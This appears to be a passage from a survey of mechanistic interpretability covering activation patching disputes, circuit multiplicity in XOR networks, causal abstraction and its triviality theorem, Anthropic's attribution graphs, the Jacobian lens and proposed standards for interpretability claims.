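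Wu and colleagues also doubt that the feed-forward direction was a finding at all, since the patch changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the model's behaviour. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still prefers the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without reversing the answer by itself. Both points are sound, and a 46.7% reduction from an average logit difference of about 3.5 is much larger than the change in that example.

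The general argument about ignored directions doesn't remove the problem with the diagonal. Patching the whole activation there changes nothing, and the value (0, 1) occurs in neither normal run. Intervening on the diagonal is a good way to control the output, but the network doesn't normally use the diagonal to separate the two inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly interpret the dispute as a disagreement about whether an explanation should describe the mechanism at work or only allow people to predict and manipulate the output.

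In their own experiments on the indirect-object circuit, Wu and colleagues trained directions to swap the position signal in the layer that contains two of the S-inhibition heads. No single head's direction reversed any predictions, and the two heads' directions together reversed less than 20% of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many heads. However, their measure counts only reversed predictions, so a head that contributes a modest share of the signal would also score zero.

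### Many circuits for one network

Even if every reported effect is real, another circuit might fit the same evidence. Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for an exhaustive search. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the answers.

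They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they tested every circuit in the network with everything outside it deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then found 45,543 ways to read these circuits' neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations, about 536 per circuit. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. This second approach requires matching a whole algorithm to the network, not just finding the parts that matter.

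Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to explain and the standard of success, but most of these explanations still disagreed about which algorithm the network uses or where it runs. Different purposes therefore can't account for the disagreement. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

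The counts need careful interpretation because two circuits can count as different when they differ by a single connection, and a network with nine units may have little in common with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search its earlier layers. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

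Their first search also used a lenient test. Each circuit only had to work with the rest of the network deleted, which corresponds to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. Several circuits could pass because the network contains redundant parts, and a completeness test might rule out many of them. The 159 matches would be harder to explain away like this, because that search tested interventions inside the full network.

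Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can accept several explanations if they all work. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. But someone who wants to know whether a network computes "at least one, but not both" or compares the two one-sided cases can't choose between these answers if both score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

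## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues patched GPT-2 first and worked out the algorithm from the results. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether a network runs it, as Méloux and colleagues did with two ways of computing XOR. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. It defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network at a higher level, as a weather map describes the air without tracking molecules. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a common language for the field and restates LIME, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering in its terms.

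### Intervening and translating

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities a person can understand, such as a running total. An alignment map assigns a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and translates that part's activations into values of the variable.

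Let *N* be the network, *A* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The alignment map supplies τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω, which translates interventions. The network implements the algorithm if, for every intervention the map covers:

τ(result of running *N* under *i*) = result of running *A* under ω(*i*)

So intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. This includes the case of no intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs.

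Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Her base input is (1, 2, 3), where *S* is 3 and the output is 6. Her source input is (4, 5, 6), where *S* is 9. If she runs the algorithm on the base input but sets *S* to 9, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. She then takes the part of the network that she thinks holds *S* and copies its activation from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where she uses an algorithm to predict the output. An output of 12 is consistent with her alignment of *S* with that part of the network, and any other output refutes it.

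One success is weak evidence, because other hypotheses may predict the same number:

| What the copied part holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 19 |

The first source can't distinguish the three partial sums, because each of its numbers is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a useless alignment would typically score about 50%.

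Even a perfect score doesn't show that the chosen part computes *a* + *b*. It might store *a* and *b* separately, with a later layer adding all three numbers at once. Copying the stored pair (4, 5) from the source still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the alignment satisfies the definition if the map translates that pair as *S* = 9, even though the map is then doing the addition. The researcher can check for this by comparing inputs with the same *S* and *c*, such as (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6). If the network has reduced the first two numbers to their sum, the part should have the same activation for both inputs.

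The part also doesn't have to be a group of neurons. Suppose one neuron computes 2*S* + *c*, another computes *S* + 2*c*, and the output is a third of their total. Both neurons hold 9 on the base input, and they hold 24 and 21 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Copying only the first neuron's source value into the base run gives an output of 11, and copying only the second's gives 10. However, the researcher can solve for *S* and *c* from the two neurons, change *S* to its source value of 9, leave *c* at 3, and compute the neurons' new values. These are 21 and 15, which give an output of 12.

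Trained networks seem to need conversions of this kind. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. Researchers could not align this algorithm with groups of neurons, but succeeded after rotating a layer's activation space. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains it to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

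### The algorithm as a representation

Causal abstraction is the clearest attempt in interpretability to define representation by intervention. In DEKI's terms, the algorithm is the vehicle, the network's mechanism is the target, and the alignment map is the key. With all three, we can calculate a definite prediction for every swap, which we can't do from the label "coffee". Causal abstraction also requires a closer match than the structuralists do, because the algorithm and the network must share the effects of interventions as well as a pattern of relations.

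The theory also offers an account of what the network's parts represent. Geiger and colleagues adopt Harding's conditions of information and use, and a third condition from the same work, that a part must be able to misrepresent the property it stands for. A part aligned with *S* gets its content from the role of *S* in the algorithm.

Misrepresentation raises the same puzzle here as it did for the pattern that responded to horses and to a cow at night. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality treats one mismatched pair as matching. An algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and on that description the network has made no mistake. A researcher can call it an error only by preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that work on large models in practice aims only at approximate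 abstraction, so this choice is likely to be common.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm that solves its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
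- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof requires interventions to use values that the network produces on some input, as interchange interventions do. In the adding network, for example, the map first converts each activation that occurs on real inputs into a list of codes, each of which identifies the whole input. One of these codes stands for *S*, although it also reveals *a*, *b* and *c* separately.

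Now the researcher swaps the *S* code from (4, 5, 6) into the list for (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this mixture, so the designer of the map can choose which activation it converts back to. The algorithm's answer is 12, so the designer picks any unused activation from which the network outputs 12. Such activations never run out, because a sufficiently small change to an activation leaves the output the same.

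An algorithm that started with *b* + *c* would fit equally well with a different map. The map identifies both inputs and supplies the activation for the right answer, so the network's later layers only need to be able to output 12. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

They regard the assumptions as reasonable. They prove that language models of the usual design with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if the computations have unlimited precision. They also found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. They concede that some networks violate the assumptions. For example, a language model may have words in its vocabulary that it can never output.

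### Experiments on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map: one that selects individual neurons, one that applies a linear change of coordinates, and one that is an invertible neural network and so can be highly nonlinear.

The first experiment used a small network that solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fit the network much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two results separate there. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

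For their second experiment, they used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave to", or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But models of all sizes reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% with random weights. The two smaller models scored somewhat lower after training than before.

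These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. By the strict definition, a random network doesn't implement the algorithm, because the two disagree without interventions. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this disagreement because it measures agreement after swaps, when the altered activation has passed through the trained map. The map most likely learned the task, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned random tags. Sutter and colleagues suspect the same even of linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy.

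The nonlinear map did not work for every algorithm. On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to learn the function that the proof describes. Geiger and colleagues write that such maps "could not even be learned", which is fair for this algorithm but not for the others.

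### Newman's pebbles and Putnam's rock

The mathematician Max Newman raised the same problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure. For example, we can pair three pebbles with a grandfather, his daughter and her son, and say that one pebble "precedes" another whenever its person is an ancestor of the other pebble's person. The pebbles then have the family's structure, but only because we defined the relation that way. Structure-matching views of scientific models face the same objection. If every relation counts, the claim that a target shares a model's structure implies little more than that the target has enough parts.

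In 1988, Hilary Putnam similarly argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton's states run A, B, A, B while a rock passes through four physical states. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", then by Putnam's argument the rock has implemented the automaton. David Chalmers replied that a matching sequence of states is not enough. The system must also have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations among them, so that it would have behaved correctly even in circumstances that did not arise.

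Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's demands because it compares the effects of interventions on separate variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, although Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the older debate. Newman could choose the relations and Putnam could choose the states, while a researcher with an unrestricted map can choose what counts as a variable. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument in one respect, because it matches an adding network only to algorithms that add, while Putnam's rock can run any program.

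### Restricting the map

One answer to Newman is to count only natural relations, not those defined for the purpose. Researchers can similarly limit the map between the network and the algorithm, and most allow only linear maps. They usually argue that if a linear rule can recover a variable from a layer, the network's next layer could easily recover it too.

The largest Pythia model's training history gives this restriction some support. The model began to master the indirect-object task at around training step 3,000. The linear map's score followed the model's performance fairly closely and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards the linear map, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

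Restricting the map to linear functions also assumes that networks store information in a form a linear map can recover. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and these networks stored a symbol's position in the size of a vector, so no linear map could separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model. What counts as such a case depends partly on how "linear" is defined. One study found the days of the week arranged in a circle in activation space. Sutter and colleagues count this as a nonlinear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same study for linear features that need more than one dimension.

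A linear map can still produce a contrived match. Suppose the adding network computes the total *T* = *a* + *b* + *c* in a single step, stores *T* next to a copy of *c*, and outputs *T*. A linear map can define *S* as *T* − *c*. To set *S* to 9 in the base run, the researcher raises *T* from 6 to 12, and the network outputs 12. The score is perfect for every pair of inputs, even though the network finished adding before the layer where the map locates *S*. Geiger and colleagues construct a similar circuit for hierarchical equality and acknowledge that many people would deny it really follows the algorithm.

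A researcher could instead prefer the simplest map that fits. But, as in the debate about probes, there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a linear map scores 90% and a slightly nonlinear one scores 97%, the researcher can't tell from the scores alone which to believe.

Fixing the map in advance is safer than training it until the outputs match. The shipbuilder knew her scaling rules before she towed the hull, and the rules also hold for other hulls. Training the map is more like choosing a scaling rule after someone has measured the liner's resistance. Ye and Cui could fix their map in advance because they had chosen the flags in Phi-3-Mini themselves. Nobody has a design like that for an ordinary network, but a researcher can still train a map on some inputs, freeze it, and test it on inputs of a different kind.

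### Generalization to new inputs

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this sort on the indirect-object task, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. Accuracy on the new names was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for all of them.

Geiger and colleagues also give generalization the most weight. They imagine a child who has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she checks whether the items in each pair match and then compares the results, she should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the directions apart. If she fails, whatever she used on the faces did not represent sameness in general. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would get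 unusual versions of a task right, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira lay between two numbers.

The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The scores of over 80% and 100% on random networks came from held-out test examples, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. The map *S* = *T* − *c* works for all numbers, so testing it on new ones would not refute it either. Testing for generalization is therefore good protection against memorised maps, but it does not rule out every contrived one.

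### Relativity to the map

Despite the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept the unrestricted definition of implementation because anyone who has the map can control the network in the algorithm's terms, changing one variable while leaving the others alone. If the aim is only to explain one fixed behaviour of one network, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could provide. But people usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and many true claims of implementation don't help them predict this.

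This position is consistent, but it means that saying only that a network implements an algorithm tells us almost nothing beyond the fact that the network solves the task, since the first follows from the second given the theorem's other assumptions. The description of the map adds information, for example that rotating one layer is enough. Without its map, an algorithm supports no definite claim about the target, just as the towed hull supports none without the scaling rules.

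Two researchers could then describe the network that stores *T* and *c* differently and both be right. One uses the map *S* = *T* − *c* and reports that the network adds *c* to a partial sum. The other works with the stored numbers and reports that the network computes the total in one step. They agree about the result of every intervention on that layer, so no swap there can decide between them. They would need other evidence, such as whether an earlier layer holds *a* + *b* before the total exists, or whether the network uses *a* + *b* in some other task.

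## Replacement models and attribution graphs

Causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers at Anthropic have tried building a substitute for the network from parts that people can label. They trace how the substitute reaches its output and treat this trace as a hypothesis about the original network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

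### Building the substitute

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, so its features describe what a layer holds. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features describe what the layer does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders for single layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

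- *a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ)*x*(ℓ)), where *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *E* is the encoder, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero;
- *ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *D*(*k*→ℓ)*a*(*k*), where *D* is the decoder and the sum runs over all layers *k* up to ℓ.

Training minimizes the squared difference between *ŷ* and the network's feed-forward outputs, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Haiku.

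The replacement model keeps the original network's attention layers but substitutes the transcoder for its feed-forward layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any single answer. Small errors in one layer alter the input to the next, so they accumulate. The reconstruction error was also larger for Haiku (21.7%, against 11.5% for the 18-layer model), so the 50% figure may not apply to Haiku.

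### Exact agreement on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record the difference between each real output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant called an error term. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers and the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier tokens. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

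This agreement is not evidence that the transcoder approximates the layer well. Suppose a layer outputs 2*x* and the transcoder outputs 1.5*x*. At *x* = 4 the layer gives 8 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 2. With that error term fixed, the corrected substitute computes 1.5*x* + 2, which matches the layer at *x* = 4. At *x* = 2 it gives 5, while the layer gives 4. A transcoder with no active features would have an error term of 8 and would also match the layer exactly at *x* = 4.

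So it matters how much of an output the features account for. In one example, a patent-office sentence ending in "telephone", paths from the prompt's words through features to the output carried 61% of the influence, and the rest counted as error. With a separate transcoder for each layer, such paths carried only 37%. In the worst case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

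Freezing attention makes the features' direct effects on one another linear. If feature *s* has the value *a*ₛ, it contributes *a*ₛ*w* to the input of a later feature *t*, where the weight *w* is fixed for that prompt. All the contributions to *t* sum to its input before the threshold is applied. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

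Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

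In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to a group labelled "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues infer that the replacement model takes two steps. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so they conclude that a shortcut operates alongside the two steps.

These findings are about the replacement model. To test them on Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value. They had chosen the labels and groups before the test.

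| Intervention on Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku gives completions that aren't capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test they took the California features from a second prompt, which had "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

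The intervention method guarantees some of these results. Lindsey and colleagues apply an intervention up to a chosen layer and hold the feed-forward outputs fixed until then, so features before that layer must respond as the graph's direct arrows predict. They acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers.

Haiku answered "Sacramento" even though "Dallas" was still in the prompt, which counts against the view that it relies only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The result is weaker evidence about what the California features do. They might represent the state, or they might only make "Sacramento" more likely regardless of the question. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could make the same swap in prompts that ask for something else about the state.

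The strength of the interventions is also a reason for caution, as it was with steering. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero changed the output too little, and they typically reported the layer at which an intervention had the largest effect. They suspect they needed these stronger interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

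### A model in the shipbuilder's sense

Of the artefacts considered so far, the local replacement model is most like the hull in the towing tank. Researchers build a second system, study it because they can read its parts, and apply what they learn to the original. The target is Haiku's computation on one prompt. The key is explicit, since each arrow gives the size of one feature's contribution to another. LIME's linear model is also a substitute, but it relates only inputs to outputs, while researchers use a replacement model to make claims about the steps in between. Its error terms record what its features fail to capture.

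But the error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the model on the original prompt, so researchers have to test it by changing something. Similarly, a shipbuilder who had corrected her tank result at one speed would have to test it at other speeds.

Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the 18-layer model. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. They also changed activations in both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, so a long chain of arrows is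 less trustworthy than an arrow between nearby layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successful ones, and even there the diagrams cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Right outputs by the wrong steps

A transcoder could reproduce every feed-forward output without following the same steps as the network. Suppose one feed-forward layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce this with two features, one for each step. It can also use a single feature that reads "Dallas" at the first layer, then writes "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the second's.

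Both versions reconstruct the outputs exactly. The sparsity penalty depends on a feature's value times the combined length of the vectors it writes. For small values the penalty is roughly proportional to that product, which totals 2 for the two features and √2, or about 1.41, for the single feature. Training therefore favours the single feature, and its graph has an arrow from Dallas to Austin with no step through Texas. If a researcher replaced "Texas" with "California" between the layers, the network would produce "Sacramento", but the single feature would still write "Austin".

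Something similar may happen in practice. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one seven-step path consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at the first layer. The average path was 3.7 steps long in the layer-by-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, and merging seven near-copies may be a harmless idealization. But the layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. If these features also reinforce each other in the network, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

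Larger transcoders reconstructed the 18-layer model's activations more accurately than smaller ones, but their responses to interventions matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and much less well in magnitude.

A cross-layer transcoder's bias toward removing intermediate steps is unlikely to have put Texas in the graph, and the Sacramento test independently supports that step. The same bias would produce direct connections like those from Dallas to Austin, and the reported tests do not show whether Haiku also has this shortcut.

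### Features grouped by hand

Researchers decided which features to group into each box in the Dallas diagram. One feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas, which matters little for this prompt. In a similar graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

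Grouping is necessary because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. As with autoencoders, the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

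Arithmetic allows a check on the labels that most topics don't, because researchers can run the model on every sum of two numbers below 100 and plot when each feature is active. These plots showed that Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features when they relied on samples of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

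With the corrected labels, the graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers inhibited the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the approximate size didn't, as expected from the graph. The 8 would also make sense if Haiku had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. But when they inhibited "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, and adding 6 to itself should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. The experiment is better evidence for the two separate paths than for any explanation of how Haiku gets the last digit.

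### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it, so it sometimes omits the main step. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

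In another example, Haiku is given three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces "B" back to the letter in the question but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further experiments found features that mark correct answers and play a crucial role, but Ameisen and colleagues could only guess at how these features direct attention.

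This limitation would be serious for a graph of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The circuit's S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention could show that the model copies "Mary" but not why it copies that name rather than "John". Wang and colleagues' diagram includes these effects on attention but omits the feed-forward layers.

Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless the question concerns something familiar. They stay active for a question about an invented "Michael Batkin", but a question about Michael Jordan suppresses them, which helps to explain why Haiku answers it. The suppressed features appear in the graph for the Jordan question only if a researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

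### Reading out words a model might say

A more recent Anthropic method does without a substitute. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would alter the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*:

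*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(ℓ)

They multiply an activation by *J* and apply the network's last step to score the tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped only the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

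An answer of 6 suggests that later layers used the animal to look up a number. Getting "ant" instead would have shown little, because the method selects vectors by their effect on the model's output. The "ant" vector might already have contained some of the answer "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers' vectors. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model computes the animal before the answer. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, swapping that step's vector produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

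They also tested a single swap with several different questions, which the California experiment had not done. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. A vector that only promoted "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly present in the lens.

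Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether the lens finds the part of an activation that affects the model's answer. They built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into two parts, a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant lens components at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those components.

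As with probes, a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

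The lens can only show concepts with one-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how words are related, so you can't tell from a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" that the spider has eight legs. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. An attribution graph can show which features led to an output on a given prompt, but it requires a transcoder that takes a lot of compute to train, and people must label many features by hand.

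The two methods have produced similar evidence about rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line that would end in that word, and they found features for the upcoming rhyme word in about half the poems they examined. With the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" at the start of a line that Sonnet 4.5 would end with "the coming fight". When they swapped it for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. The lens provides a more independent check than retraining an autoencoder would, because it uses no learned dictionary. The check is still imperfect, since both methods approximate the network by linear effects and the researchers applied them to different models.

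## Proposed standards for what an interpretability result may claim

Circuits, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens each have their own tests, so a researcher who switches methods has to work out again what a good result lets her claim. Since 2025, several groups have proposed standards meant to cover every method. The groups disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation and about what evidence a claim such as "this feature represents deception" requires.

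Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a language model that is usually active when the model says something false in a role-play, and rarely active otherwise. Raising the feature makes the model say more false things, and deleting it makes the model more truthful on the prompts she tried. The feature might stand for an intention to mislead, but it might also stand for fiction, falsehood of any kind, or the topic of lying, which also comes up in honest writing about fraud.

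### The realist view

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain structure that researchers can discover, because a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities from its training data, and these regularities shape its internal computation. They call the ideal description of that computation the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer. This is stricter than the faithfulness score for the indirect-object circuit, which compared only outputs. They also want explanations to be concise, since a complete printout of the computation would match every activation without helping anyone understand the network.

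They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself. A deployed assistant also includes software that samples words and runs tools, so an account of its behaviour based on its written reasoning is an explanation of the whole system.
- Ontic: it refers to real things. An explanation on which the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails, because there is no aether.
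- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a law. A mechanism for the same fact is that heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The ontic condition is the hardest to check, since no instrument can detect whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which holds that a theory that predicts new observations well is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. They apply this first to networks, concluding that successful ones probably contain patterns that correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions show that those activations meet Harding's conditions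 for representation, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. Their example is an account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

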